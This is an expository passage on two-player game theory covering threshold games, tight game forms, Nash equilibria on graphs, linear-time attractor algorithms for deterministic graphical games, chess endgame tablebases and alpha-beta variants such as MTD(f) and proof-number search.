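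This check requires a solver that looks for winning strategies for both players. A solver that checks only whether Max can win, and counts every other case as a win for Min, would report a value of −1 for matching pennies, which is only the pure maximin. A solver that checks only whether Min can win would report +1. Checking one player is enough only if a theorem guarantees that the threshold games are determined. In a simultaneous-move game, where each position has its own small table of choices, a single position like matching pennies can be enough to make determinacy fail.

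### Tight game forms

So far the payoffs have been fixed, but we can also ask which tables have a saddle point whatever the payoffs are. A game form is a table that lists an outcome for each pair of strategies, with no payoffs yet assigned to the outcomes. It is tight if, for every way of splitting the outcomes into two sets, either Max has a row whose outcomes all lie in the first set or Min has a column whose outcomes all lie in the second.

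These two forms have different answers:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | a | a |
| **Row 2** | b | c |

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | a | b |
| **Row 2** | b | a |

The form with rows (a, a) and (b, c) is tight. If Max's set contains a, Max wins with row 1. If Min's set contains a and b, Min wins with column 1. If Min's set contains a and c, Min wins with column 2. Otherwise, Min's set contains only a, and Max wins with row 2. This form describes a game with visible moves, in which Max can choose a or let Min choose between b and c.

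The form with rows (a, b) and (b, a) is not tight. If Max's set is {a} and Min's set is {b}, no row is all a and no column is all b. This is matching pennies, where a means "match" and b means "differ".

Tightness can be defined equivalently in terms of replies. Suppose Min has a plan for answering each row after seeing it, and Max has a plan for answering each column after seeing it. The form is tight exactly when every such plan for Min shares at least one possible outcome with every such plan for Max. In matching pennies, Min can answer so that the coins always differ, and Max can answer so that they always match. These two plans share no outcome, so the form is not tight.

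To see that the definitions agree, suppose a split leaves Max without a suitable row and Min without a suitable column. Every row then contains an outcome from Min's set, so Min can reply to any row with one. Likewise, every column contains an outcome from Max's set, so Max can reply to any column with one, and these two plans have no common outcome. Conversely, if two plans have no common outcome, let Min's set contain the outcomes that Min's plan can produce, and let Max's set contain all the others. Then no row lies entirely in Max's set and no column lies entirely in Min's. Tightness therefore means that seeing the opponent's choice first never changes who can win.

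### Why tightness is the right test

A game form has a pure saddle point for all zero-sum payoffs exactly when it is tight. If every zero-sum game on the form has a saddle point, then every split of the outcomes has a winner, because each split is a win-or-lose game on the form, so the form is tight. Conversely, for any payoffs on a tight form, each threshold t splits the outcomes into those with payoff at least t and those with a lower payoff. One player wins each of these splits because the form is tight, and the threshold theorem then gives a saddle point.

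A game form is therefore tight exactly when it has a saddle point for every win-or-lose payoff, and exactly when it has one for every zero-sum payoff. Gurvich and Naumova (2022), in *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms*, write that Jack Edmonds and D. R. Fulkerson showed this in 1970. Gurvich (2018), in *Backward induction in presence of cycles*, notes that Edmonds and Fulkerson called the result the Bottle-Neck Extrema Theorem and that he later found it independently.

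A game can have a saddle point even if its form is not tight. An example is the table with rows (4, 2, 5), (1, 0, 6) and (3, 2, 1), whose seven distinct numbers also serve as names of outcomes. With these numbers as payoffs, the value is 2. But if only outcomes 0 and 1 are wins for Max, neither player has a winning strategy. A zero-sum game with seven payoffs has only six thresholds worth testing, whereas its form has 2⁷ = 128 ways to split the outcomes into wins and losses.

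If both players have at least two strategies, a tight form must repeat some outcome. If all entries were different, one could pick an entry from each column, not all from the same row, and let these be Max's set. This set contains no complete row, so Max has no winning strategy, and it has an entry in every column, so Min has none either. Merging outcomes keeps a tight form tight, because every split of the merged outcomes is also a split of the original ones. In chess, for example, one can treat all the ways of drawing as a single outcome.

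Some games without visible moves also have tight forms. Gurvich and Naumova (2021), in *Computing lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games*, give several examples, including voting by veto. Suppose there are three outcomes, and each player secretly vetoes one. If the vetoes differ, the remaining outcome occurs. If both players veto the same outcome, a fixed rule chooses one of the other two:

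| | Min vetoes c | Min vetoes b | Min vetoes a |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Max vetoes c** | a | a | b |
| **Max vetoes b** | a | c | c |
| **Max vetoes a** | b | c | b |

However the three outcomes are split between the players, one player's set contains at least two of them, and that player wins by vetoing the other one. The game form is therefore tight. If a, b and c have payoffs 1, 2 and 3, Max vetoes a, Min vetoes c, and the value is 2.

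No game tree with visible moves has this table. In a table from such a tree, the cells with a given outcome fill a box, meaning all the cells where some set of rows crosses some set of columns. The outcome a breaks this rule because it occurs in the first two rows and the first two columns, but the cell in the second row and second column contains c. Gurvich and Naumova's 2022 paper cites the result that a form comes from a game tree with visible moves if and only if it is tight and every outcome fills a box.

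Testing a large form for tightness can be hard because the number of splits doubles with each new outcome. In their 2021 paper, Gurvich and Naumova listed finding a polynomial-time test as an open problem and pointed to a quasi-polynomial one by Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan. For games on graphs, it is usually easier to prove that every win-or-lose version is determined.

### Two players whose interests are not opposed

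In 1975 Vladimir Gurvich extended the theorem from zero-sum games to two players with arbitrary payoffs, showing that a tight form always has a pure Nash equilibrium. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so a saddle point is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

Gurvich later gave a proof that also works as an algorithm. Call the players Alice and Bob. The algorithm sorts outcomes into a pile that is bad for Alice, a pile that is bad for Bob, and a pile of undecided outcomes, which at first contains all of them. It follows two rules:

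- No outcome in a player's bad pile is better for that player than any undecided outcome.
- Bob cannot force an outcome from Alice's bad pile, and Alice cannot force one from Bob's.

The algorithm moves outcomes out of the undecided pile for as long as it can without breaking either rule. It cannot empty that pile. If it did, every outcome would be in one of the two bad piles. Bob cannot force an outcome from Alice's pile, so by tightness Alice could force one from Bob's, which would break the second rule.

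When the algorithm gets stuck, let z be Alice's worst undecided outcome. Adding z to her bad pile must break the second rule, so Bob has a strategy that forces either z or an outcome already in that pile. Alice can get nothing better than z against this strategy. The rule must also break if we add to Bob's bad pile every undecided outcome that he likes no better than z, so Alice has a strategy against which Bob can get nothing better than z. The only outcome that both strategies allow is z, so they form a Nash equilibrium. With p outcomes, the algorithm solves at most 2p win-or-lose games. Le Roux's method needs at most p calls that only name the winner and two more that return a strategy.

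Such an equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. Suppose the form has rows (a, a) and (b, c), and Alice chooses the row. Alice prefers b to a and a to c, while Bob prefers b to c and c to a. The algorithm puts c in Alice's bad pile and then stops with z = a. Alice chooses row 1, which gives a, because Bob plans to answer row 2 with c. But if Alice did choose row 2, Bob would do better with column 1, which gives b, the favourite outcome of both. Row 2 and column 1 therefore form another equilibrium, with outcome b. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, all saddle points have the same value.

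The extension also requires that the payoffs of different outcomes can vary independently. In games where the payoff is a long-run average of numbers on edges, cycles that share an edge do not have independent payoffs. Gurvich and Naumova report that the zero-sum versions of these games always have a pure saddle point. They also report that one version with arbitrary payoffs, in which each player owns three positions, has no equilibrium in positional strategies.

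### Why the extension fails for three players

In the two-player proof, Bob has a strategy that limits Alice's payoff, Alice has one that limits Bob's, and together these strategies fix the outcome. With a third player, Carol, limiting Alice's payoff may require a joint plan by Bob and Carol, and limiting Bob's may require one by Alice and Carol. The two plans may require different moves from Carol.

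Le Roux gives a small example in which Alice, Bob and Carol each choose left or right, and the outcome is x, y or z. Alice prefers x to y and y to z, while Bob and Carol have the reverse preferences.

| | Carol left, Bob left | Carol left, Bob right | Carol right, Bob left | Carol right, Bob right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice left** | y | y | z | z |
| **Alice right** | z | y | x | x |

In every cell, some player gains by deviating. If Alice and Carol both choose left, Carol gains by switching to right. If Alice chooses right and Carol chooses left, either Alice gains by changing the outcome from z to y, or Bob gains by changing it from y to z. If Carol chooses right, Alice gains by changing the outcome from z to x if she chose left, and Carol gains by switching to left if Alice chose right. Yet Le Roux proves that an equilibrium exists whenever each player only divides the outcomes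 into good and bad ones. So a three-player game can lack a pure equilibrium even when all its two-payoff versions have one.

The failure also occurs on graphs with visible moves. Boros, Gurvich and colleagues (2016), in *A three-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria*, found an example with only seven positions:

- Alice starts and moves to p or r.
- At p, Bob ends the game with outcome 1 or moves to q.
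- At q, Bob ends the game with outcome 2 or moves to r.
- At r, Carol ends the game with outcome 3 or moves to q.

Play can cycle between q and r forever, which is a fourth outcome. Alice prefers both outcome 2 and endless play to outcome 1, and outcome 1 to outcome 3. Bob ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as 3, 1, 2, endless play. Carol prefers both outcome 1 and endless play to outcome 3, and outcome 3 to outcome 2.

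Suppose the players use positional strategies and Carol ends the game at r. If Bob plans to move on at both p and q, the outcome is 3, and Carol gains by moving to q, which makes the play endless. Now suppose Bob plans anything else. If Alice goes to r, she would gain by going to p instead. If she goes to p, Bob would gain by steering the play to outcome 3.

Now suppose Carol moves from r to q. If Bob's strategy at q is to move back to r, any play that reaches q is endless, and he would gain by ending it at q. If he ends the game at p instead, Alice gains by going to r. If Bob's strategy at q is to end the game, Carol gains by ending it at r whenever Alice goes to r. If Alice goes to p, Bob prefers to end the game there with outcome 1, and then Alice gains by going to r for outcome 2. So no combination is an equilibrium.

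Memory solves the problem in this game. Suppose Alice moves to p, where Bob ends the game with outcome 1. If the play reaches r instead, Carol ends the game with outcome 3 if Alice moved directly to r, and moves to q if Bob brought the play there. Alice and Bob would then each do worse by deviating. Le Roux and Pauly prove that, under fairly general conditions, players with finite memory can use such threats to form a pure equilibrium in games on graphs with any number of players.

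Tightness can also be defined for more than two players, by comparing what a group can force with what everyone else can prevent. Boros and colleagues point out that their seven-position game is tight in this sense but has no positional equilibrium. They also cite a three-player form that has an equilibrium for all payoffs but is not tight. So with three players, tightness is neither sufficient nor necessary to guarantee an equilibrium for all payoffs. Positional equilibria do exist in some special cases. Boros, Gurvich and Makino (2025), in *On Nash Equilibria in Play-Once and Terminal Deterministic Graphical Games*, proved that they exist whenever each player owns only one position.

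### Infinitely many payoffs

The proof of the threshold theorem uses the highest payoff at which Max wins, which may not exist if there are infinitely many payoffs. For example, in a version of the earlier loop game, the payoff is 1 − 1/k for leaving after k ≥ 1 rounds and still 0 for never leaving. Max wins at threshold 0.9 by leaving after 10 rounds and at threshold 0.99 by leaving after 100. In general, Max wins at any threshold t below 1 by leaving after at least 1/(1 − t) rounds. Min wins at threshold 1 however the players move, because every payoff is below 1.

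Every threshold game is therefore determined, but the game has no saddle point, because no strategy attains the value of 1. Binary search between 0 and 1 can still approximate the value. After ten calls, Max has won at threshold 1023/1024 by leaving after 1,024 rounds, and each further call doubles the number of rounds.

If looping forever paid 1 instead of 0, Max could get the full value by never leaving. Le Roux and Pauly's "Mont" condition separates the two cases. In its simplest form, it requires that if every extra round of a loop improves the final result, then looping forever is better than leaving at once. The game violates this condition when looping forever pays 0.

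The value can even be infinite. Bruyère and colleagues describe a payoff that counts the positions a play visits before reaching a target, where never reaching it is the worst result for Max. If Max owns a loop on the way to the target, Max can win at every finite threshold by going around the loop enough times, but must eventually leave it.

Without further assumptions about the game, the theorem holds only if the set of payoffs is finite. Any infinite set of numbers contains an infinite sequence that is either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. If Max can choose any number from an increasing sequence, or Min any number from a decreasing one, that player has no best choice, even though every threshold game is determined.

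But a game with infinitely many payoffs has a saddle point if its threshold games are determined and each player has a finite set of strategies that includes a winning one for every threshold game that player can win. Le Roux and Pauly prove a general version of this result. Among finitely many strategies for Max, one has the highest guarantee, and it wins at every threshold at which any of the others wins. The same argument gives Min a best strategy. A finite graph has only finitely many positional strategies, so the theorem applies if, in every threshold game, one of the players has a winning positional strategy. Positional strategies are not enough in the loop game, where Max must count to a higher number to win at each higher threshold.

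## Solving games that end at paid positions

In many games, only the terminal positions carry payoffs, and a play that never ends counts as a draw with payoff 0. If the payoffs are already sorted, one can solve such a game in time proportional to the number of edges. The method works back from the terminal positions, as backward induction does, but it also works on graphs with cycles. If endless play has a payoff other than 0, one can subtract that number from every payoff, solve the game, and add the number back to the resulting values.

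### A graph on which backward induction stalls

This graph has four positions besides its terminal ones:

| Position | Who moves | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | Max | go to b, or end with payoff 2 |
| **b** | Min | go to c, or end with payoff 5 |
| **c** | Max | go to a, or go to d |
| **d** | Min | end with payoff −1, or end with payoff 3 |

Backward induction gives v(d) = −1, because both moves from d end the game and Min prefers −1 to 3. It can't go any further, because the value at a depends on the value at b, which depends on the value at c, which depends on the value at a.

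Treated as equations, the rules of backward induction don't determine the value, because they don't include the payoff for endless play. The equations are v(a) = max(2, v(b)), v(b) = min(5, v(c)) and v(c) = max(v(a), −1), and they hold whenever v(a), v(b) and v(c) all equal the same number from 2 to 5.

Ending the game with payoff 0 as soon as a position repeats also makes it finite. Andersson (2009), in *Perfect-Information Games with Cycles*, notes that the starting position keeps its value under this rule, but that the graph can become exponentially larger, because each position now has to include the path that led to it. The values computed for other positions can also be wrong. If play starts at a, returning from c to a ends the game with 0, so c gets 0, b gets 0 and a gets 2. If play starts at b, b gets 2. Both starting positions get their correct values, but a program that stored the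 0 for b during the first search and reused it in the second would be wrong.

### Computing an attractor

Thresholds avoid these problems. For a threshold t above 0, endless play is a loss for Max, so Max has to reach a terminal position that pays at least t. Max can do this exactly from the positions in the attractor of those terminals, which the following algorithm computes:

1. Give each of Min's positions a counter equal to the number of moves from it. Put all the target positions in the attractor and on a list of positions to process.
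2. Take a position v off the list. Look at every edge into v from a position u that is not yet in the attractor.
   - If u belongs to Max, add u to the attractor and to the list, and record the move from u to v.
   - If u belongs to Min, subtract 1 from u's counter. If the counter is now 0, add u to the attractor and to the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty.

With a threshold of 2, the targets in the example graph are the terminals with payoffs 2, 3 and 5. The counters at b and d both start at 2.

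| Position processed | Edge into it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| terminal 5 | from b | b's counter falls to 1 |
| terminal 3 | from d | d's counter falls to 1 |
| terminal 2 | from a | a joins, with the move "end with 2" |
| a | from c | c joins, with the move "go to a" |
| c | from b | b's counter falls to 0, so b joins |
| b | from a | none, because a has already joined |

Max can therefore guarantee at least 2 from a, b and c, but not from d, where Min can end the game with −1. At threshold 3, the targets are the terminals that pay 3 and 5. The counters at b and d fall to 1 and the algorithm stops, so Max cannot guarantee 3 from any of the four positions. The value at a, b and c is 2.

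The algorithm processes each edge at most once, when it removes the position that the edge leads to from the list. Its running time is therefore O(m), where m is the number of edges. The counters make this possible. A simpler method would check the whole graph in rounds, each time adding Max's positions with a move into the attractor and Min's positions with no move out of it. On a chain of a million positions, that could take a million rounds of a million checks each.

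*Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (2016) credits the faster bound to Beeri in 1980 and Immerman in 1981. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) describes a version with counters that start at 0 and count up. It creates a position's counter only when it first finds a move from that position into the attractor, so the work depends on the number of edges into the attractor, not on the size of the whole graph. This helps in algorithms for endless games, which may compute many small attractors in one large graph. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Games on Graphs*, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time solution of games with a target set the most fundamental result in the book.

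### Why both players get positional strategies

We number the positions in the order they join the attractor. At each of Max's positions in the attractor, Max plays the recorded move. This leads to a position with a lower number, because the algorithm was processing that position when it added the current one. At Min's positions in the attractor, every move leads to a lower number, because the counter reaches 0 only after the algorithm has processed the position that each move leads to. The number therefore falls at each step, whatever Min does, and the play must reach a target. No position repeats, so the play takes fewer moves than there are positions in the attractor.

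Now consider a position outside the attractor:

- If it belongs to Max, no move leads into the attractor, since otherwise the algorithm would have added the position.
- If it belongs to Min, at least one move leads to another position outside, since otherwise its counter would have reached 0.

Min chooses one such move at each position and always plays it. The play then stays outside the attractor, so it either goes on forever or ends at a terminal position that is not a target. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) uses the term "closed set" for a region where one player can keep the play inside, whatever the other does.

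From each position, one of the players can therefore win with a positional strategy. This strategy also wins against an opponent who uses memory or chance, as with backward induction. The proof doesn't depend on the theorems of Gale and Stewart or Martin. Together with the threshold theorem, this result implies that every game of this kind has a saddle point in positional strategies.

### Thresholds at which endless play wins

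If the threshold t is 0 or less, endless play has a payoff of at least t, so Max wins it. To win, Min must force the play to a terminal position with a payoff below t, so the same algorithm applies with the players' roles exchanged.

At threshold 0 in the example, Min's only target is the terminal with payoff −1. Position d joins Min's attractor at once, so its value is −1. Max can move from c to a instead of d, so c doesn't join, and neither do a and b.

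Suppose the payoff at a is −2 instead of 2. At threshold 3, Max still cannot force a win from any of the four positions. At threshold 0, Min's targets are the terminals with payoffs −2 and −1, and again only d joins them. Max can avoid the −2 by moving from a to b and avoid d by moving from c to a. Min could end the game at b, but the payoff would be 5. The value at a, b and c is therefore 0, and the players reach it by going round the cycle forever.

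| Position | Value if a can end with 2 | Value if a can end with −2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2 | 0 |
| **b** | 2 | 0 |
| **c** | 2 | 0 |
| **d** | −1 | −1 |

A program that computes Max's attractor at every threshold can return the wrong value. In the second version, the terminals with payoff at least 0 are 3 and 5, and Max cannot force the play to either. The program would therefore treat threshold 0 as a loss for Max and return a negative value at a, although Max can always avoid losing there.

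### Why an equally good position may be a bad move

In a graph without cycles, Max plays perfectly by always moving to a position with the same value as the current one. With cycles, this rule can fail. In the first version of the example, a, b and c all have value 2. Suppose Max follows this rule by always moving from a to b and from c to a. If Min always moves from b to c, the play never ends, and Max gets 0 instead of 2.

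Max can use the order in which positions join the attractor to decide which moves to avoid. Position a joins first, then c, then b. Moving from c to a makes progress towards the payoff because a joined earlier than c. At a, Max should end the game rather than move to b, which joined later.

Andersson gives the chess endgame of king and queen against king as another example. Practically every position is a win for the side with the queen, but a player who only stays in winning positions may never give checkmate. This problem affects only a player who needs the play to end. At a position with value 2, Min can safely choose any move that keeps the value at 2, because endless play would be even better for Min.

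A table of correct values is therefore not yet a strategy. *Deterministic Graphical Games Revisited* (Andersson, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) shows how to recover optimal strategies from such a table in linear time. The method first deletes every edge that joins two positions with different values, which leaves pieces in which all positions have the same value. It then runs the attractor algorithm in each piece with a nonzero value, for Max if the value is positive and for Min if it is negative. In a piece with value 0, any remaining move is optimal. In the example, the edges from a to the 2, from a to b, from b to c and from c to a remain in one piece. Starting from the 2, the algorithm adds a, c and b in that order and records the right moves for Max.

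### Washburn's games and a single pass for all payoffs

Alan Washburn's *Deterministic graphical games* (1990) introduced the general model, which allows any numbers as payoffs at the terminal positions and gives endless play a payoff of 0. "Deterministic" means that chance plays no part, and "graphical" means that the game takes place on a graph. Chess without stopping rules is such a game, with payoffs −1, 0 and 1. Washburn credited Hugh Everett with proving that optimal strategies exist, but Andersson points out that Everett's theorem covers a wider class of games and only guarantees that players can get as close to the value as they like. The attractor proof shows that optimal strategies do exist in deterministic graphical games.

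Washburn's algorithm finds the value of every position and optimal strategies for both players. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of positions, which for 100,000 positions means about 10^15 steps. Computing a separate attractor for each of k terminal payoffs takes time proportional to mk. Andersson and his co-authors Andersson and colleagues found that a single pass is enough once the payoffs are in order:

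1. Go through the terminals with positive payoffs from the highest to the lowest. For each one, continue the attractor algorithm for Max with the counters as they stand, and give every position that joins the payoff of that terminal as its label.
2. Go through the terminals with negative payoffs from the lowest to the highest, in the same way but with the players' roles exchanged.
3. Give all remaining positions the label 0.

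In the first version of the example, the 5 and the 3 only lower the counters at b and d. The 2 then labels a, c and b, and the −1 labels d. In the second version, the 5 and the 3 again only lower these counters. The −2 labels nothing, because Max has another move at a. The −1 labels d, and a, b and c are left with 0.

For any t > 0, once the pass has processed all terminals that pay at least t, the labelled positions are exactly those in Max's attractor at threshold t. A positive label is therefore the highest threshold at which Max wins, which is the position's value. The same argument with the players' roles exchanged shows that the negative labels are correct. Each position goes on the list only once, so the total time is O(m) regardless of the number of payoffs.

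The order in which the pass processes payoffs matters. If Max owns a position with moves to a payoff of 2 and a payoff of 5, and the pass reaches the 2 first, it labels Max's position 2 instead of 5.

The pass also yields strategies that are optimal from every starting position. Max plays the recorded moves. At a Min position with a positive label, Min plays the move that brought the counter to 0, because it leads to a position with the same label and no other move leads to a lower one. In the example, Min moves from b to c.

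Romein and Bal solved awari, a board game in which players capture stones. The payoff is the difference between the two players' captures and ranges from −48 to 48. Romein and Bal left captured stones out of the description of a position to keep the graph smaller, then made one backward pass for each possible payoff. Awari is a draw with perfect play. Andersson notes that the same approach solves any of Washburn's games in time proportional to mk.

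### How much sorting a solution needs

Sorting k payoffs takes about k log₂ k comparisons, so the single-pass method takes O(m + k log k) time. For a million terminals, sorting takes about 20 million comparisons, which can exceed the rest of the work.

Finding the values of all positions may require this many comparisons. Suppose a position of Max's and a position of Min's both have moves to the same two terminals. The value of Max's position is the higher payoff and the value of Min's is the lower, so finding both values sorts the two payoffs. Many such pairs can be connected to form a graph without cycles in which the values of the last k positions are the k payoffs in sorted order. Any algorithm that finds all these values by comparing payoffs therefore sorts them, which takes on the order of k log k comparisons in the worst case.

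Solving a game from one starting position may require less than solving it from all of them. In Andersson and colleagues' terms, a "weak solution" gives the value of one starting position and strategies that are optimal from there, while a "strong solution" gives the values of all positions and strategies that are optimal from every position. If the example starts at a, Max ends the game at once, so a weak solution can include the bad move from c to d, but a strong solution can't, because Max would lose 3 by making that move in a game that starts at c.

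For a weak solution, the algorithm merges terminals with neighbouring payoffs and treats each group as a single terminal. It starts by merging all positive terminals into one and all negative ones into another, which shows whether the value of the starting position is positive, negative or 0. If it is 0, the search for the value is over. If it is positive, the algorithm discards all positions whose values are not positive and repeats these steps (the negative case is similar):

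1. If r terminals remain, split them into groups of at most r/2^(m/r) terminals, so that every payoff in one group is higher than every payoff in the next.
2. Merge each group into one terminal and solve the resulting game in a single pass. The groups are in order, even though the payoffs within a group are not.
3. Keep only the group that contains the value of the starting position, and the positions whose values are in that group.

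When the permitted size of a group falls below 1, the algorithm sorts the remaining payoffs and finishes with an ordinary pass. Each round takes O(m) time. The algorithm splits the payoffs by repeatedly finding the median, and the roughly m/r halvings, each taking time proportional to r, take time proportional to m in total.

For example, suppose a graph has 2^20 terminals (about a million) and four times as many edges. The first groups can have at most 2^20/2^4 = 65,536 terminals, so four rounds of halving are enough. Only 65,536 terminals then remain. The next permitted group size is far below 1, so these terminals must be fully sorted, which takes about a million comparisons. Sorting the original list would take about 21 million.

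The exact bound on the running time is

O(m + m(log\* m − log\*(m/k)))

where log\* x is the number of times one has to take the logarithm, starting from x, to get down to 1 or less. This function grows extremely slowly. It is 4 for 65,536 and only 5 for 2^65,536, so the running time is linear for all practical purposes.

A simpler method by Mike Paterson, which Andersson and his co-authors include, splits the terminals in half each round. It needs only O(k) comparisons because the number of terminals halves every round, but it takes O(m log k) time because each of the roughly log₂ k rounds may go through the whole graph. Switching to sorting once few enough terminals are left reduces the time to O(m log log k).

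### A claimed linear-time algorithm

*Bottleneck Paths and Trees and Deterministic Graphical Games* (Chechik, Kaplan and colleagues, 2016) announced an algorithm that solves the game for one starting position in O(m) time. It also halves the terminals, but is designed to avoid going through the whole graph in each round. After discarding every position without a positive value, it runs two searches side by side, one for Max's attractor to the upper half of the terminals and one for Min's attractor to the lower half. When either search finishes, the algorithm assumes that the positions that search hasn't found belong to the other half. The time spent is then at most proportional to the number of edges it can delete.

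The first version of the example shows a gap in the proof. Without d, the lower half contains the terminal 2 and the upper half contains 3 and 5. Max cannot force the play to the upper half, because Min can move from b to c. Min cannot force the play to the terminal 2 either, because Max can keep the play going forever by moving from a to b. Endless play would be bad for Max, so the value at a is 2, but attractors don't reflect this. Both searches stop after one edge without finding a, b or c. If Min's search stops first, the algorithm puts all three in the upper half, although their value is 2.

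The bottleneck path problem gives another reason to doubt the linear-time result. In this problem, each edge of a directed graph has a positive number, and the task is to find a path from s to t whose lowest number is as high as possible. We can turn the problem into one of Washburn's games. Max chooses the next edge, and Min either ends the game with that edge's number as the payoff or lets Max cross it. Reaching t gives a higher payoff than any edge. The value at s is then the lowest number on the best path, and the game has only about three times as many edges as the original graph. A linear-time algorithm for the games would therefore also find bottleneck paths in linear time, and Chechik and colleagues list whether that can be done as an open problem. Unless the proof is repaired, the almost-linear bound is safer to rely on.

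### Using many processors

Deciding whether a player can force the play to a target is P-complete. This means that the problem can be solved in polynomial time, and that every other yes-or-no problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into it using very little memory. These games are so general because they can represent logic circuits. Each OR gate becomes a position where Max moves, and each AND gate becomes a position where Min moves. The moves from a gate lead to the gates or inputs that feed it, and the true inputs are the targets. Max can force a win from the output gate exactly when the circuit's output is true.

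P-completeness suggests that these games cannot always be solved very quickly in parallel. If a polynomial number of processors could always solve them in time polynomial in log n, where n is the size of the graph, they could do the same for every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

If Max owned every position, processors could look for paths of length 1, then join them into paths of length 2, 4, 8 and so on, and finish in about log₂ n rounds. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for games in which Min also moves. Processors can still share the work of a single round, as Romein and Bal did to solve awari. The speedup is greater when more positions join the attractor in the same round.

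## Applying the method to chess endgames, checkers and Othello

Chess, checkers and Othello all end at positions with known payoffs, so the attractor algorithm solves them in principle. But their graphs are far too large to store in full: checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions and Othello about 10^28. Programs either work backwards from final positions, through a part of the graph that fits on disk, or search forwards from the starting position, through the positions needed for a proof.

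### Chess endgame tables

When only a few pieces are left, a computer can run the attractor algorithm over every arrangement of them. Game programmers call this retrograde analysis. The program starts from the checkmates, works backwards to find the positions from which either player can force one, and counts the rest, including stalemates, as draws.

Suppose White has a king on g6 and a queen on b7, and Black has only a king on g8. If Black is to move, the king can go only to f8 or h8. White then gives checkmate by moving the queen to f7 or g7, respectively. The program marks these two checkmates first, then the positions just before them as wins for White, and then the original position as a loss for Black.

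Captures and promotions change which pieces are on the board, so a program must solve the endgames in a particular order. It needs all the seven-piece tables before it can build those for eight pieces (kings included). It then solves the eight-piece endgames without pawns, those with one pawn, and so on up to six. The table for rook and three pawns against rook and pawn depends on 175 eight-piece endgames, according to *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess website Lichess. Allowing promotion only to a queen would reduce that number to 8, but some positions would get the wrong value.

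Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set of seven-piece tables, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The newest tables cover eight-piece positions with an "opposing pair", a white pawn and a black pawn that block each other's path to promotion. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, and a capture leads to a seven-piece table, so these endgames don't depend on the other eight-piece tables.

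| Set of positions | Legal positions | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| All with seven pieces | 4.2 × 10^14 | complete |
| Eight pieces with an opposing pair | 5.0 × 10^14 | available, 63 TiB |
| All with eight pieces | 3.8 × 10^16 | not yet computed |

The new tables cover 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endgames that occur in real games. They leave out endgames in which one side has only a king and a pawn.

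De Man, who posts as syzygy, wrote in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* that his new program could in principle compute the full set of 8-piece tables on ordinary hardware, though he doesn't expect the set to be finished before the end of 2030. In the same discussion, Koistinen (2026) estimated that computing White's wins would take about three years with 150 large hard drives, at five hours per table. De Man replied that five hours was far too optimistic.

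Because correct values alone don't ensure progress towards a win, most tables also store a distance. This may be the number of moves to checkmate, or to the next capture, promotion or checkmate. Neither distance accounts for the fifty-move rule, which allows a player to claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The seven-piece tables instead count the moves to the next capture, pawn move or checkmate, which lets the winner avoid such a draw whenever possible.

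### Asking one threshold question at a time

Forward search needs a way to skip most of the graph. The standard method, alpha-beta search, keeps a lower limit α and an upper limit β and ignores moves that cannot bring the value between them. A null-window search sets the two limits so close together that it tests only whether the value is at least t. Once Min has a reply that keeps the payoff below t, the program can reject Max's move without looking at the other replies.

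In this tree, Max chooses A, B or C, and Min then chooses one of three payoffs:

| Max's move | Payoffs Min can choose |
|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 9, 7 |
| **B** | 3, 8, 6 |
| **C** | 6, 5, 8 |

Suppose the program starts with a guess of 7 and reads the payoffs from left to right.

| Threshold | New payoffs read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4, 3, 6 | Max cannot get 7, and the value is at most 6 |
| 6 | 5 | Max cannot get 6, and the value is at most 5 |
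| 5 | 8 | Max can get 5 by choosing C |

The value is 5, and the program has read only five of the nine payoffs. The first test gives an upper bound of 6, rather than "less than 7", because Min can limit Max to 4, 3 and 6 after the three moves. The program stores what it has read in a transposition table, a large table of positions and their results, so later tests don't repeat the work.

This method is MTD(f), where f is the initial guess. In *Best-First and Depth-First Minimax Search in Practice* (2015), Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues found that it typically needs three to six tests. In their chess program it examined about 10% fewer final positions than NegaScout, the method most programmers then preferred. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) also describes a version that tests the midpoint of the remaining range, as binary search does.

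NegaScout derives from Judea Pearl's SCOUT, which computes the value of one move exactly and then tests whether each of the other moves is better. If a move is better, SCOUT searches it again for its exact value. In the example, if SCOUT starts with C, it gets a value of 5, and the payoffs 4 and 3 then rule out A and B, so it also reads five payoffs. If it starts with A, it reads seven.

Proving the value of this tree requires at least five final positions. In a tree with w moves at each position and a depth of d moves, the smallest proof contains w^⌊d/2⌋ + w^⌈d/2⌉ − 1 final positions, where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. With ten moves at each position and a depth of ten, this is 199,999 of the ten billion final positions. A program gets near this minimum only if it usually tries the best move first.

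### Proof-number search

Proof-number search looks for short proofs, since a question can have short proofs in one part of the tree and very long ones elsewhere. It gives each position a proof number, a lower bound on how many more positions the program must prove are wins for Max before it can prove that this one is. The number is 1 for an unexamined position, 0 for a proven win and infinite for a proven loss. Where Max moves, it is the smallest of the next positions' proof numbers, because Max needs only one winning move. Where Min moves, it is their sum, because Max must win against every reply.

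Suppose Max can move to p, where Min has five replies, or to q, where Min has two, and the program has examined none of these replies. The proof numbers of p and q are 5 and 2, so the program searches below q first. If it finds that one of Min's two replies there wins for Min, q's proof number becomes infinite and the program switches to p. The program also keeps a disproof number, computed with minimum and sum exchanged, for proving that Max cannot win. A later version, df-pn, searches depth first and needs less memory.

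### Checkers

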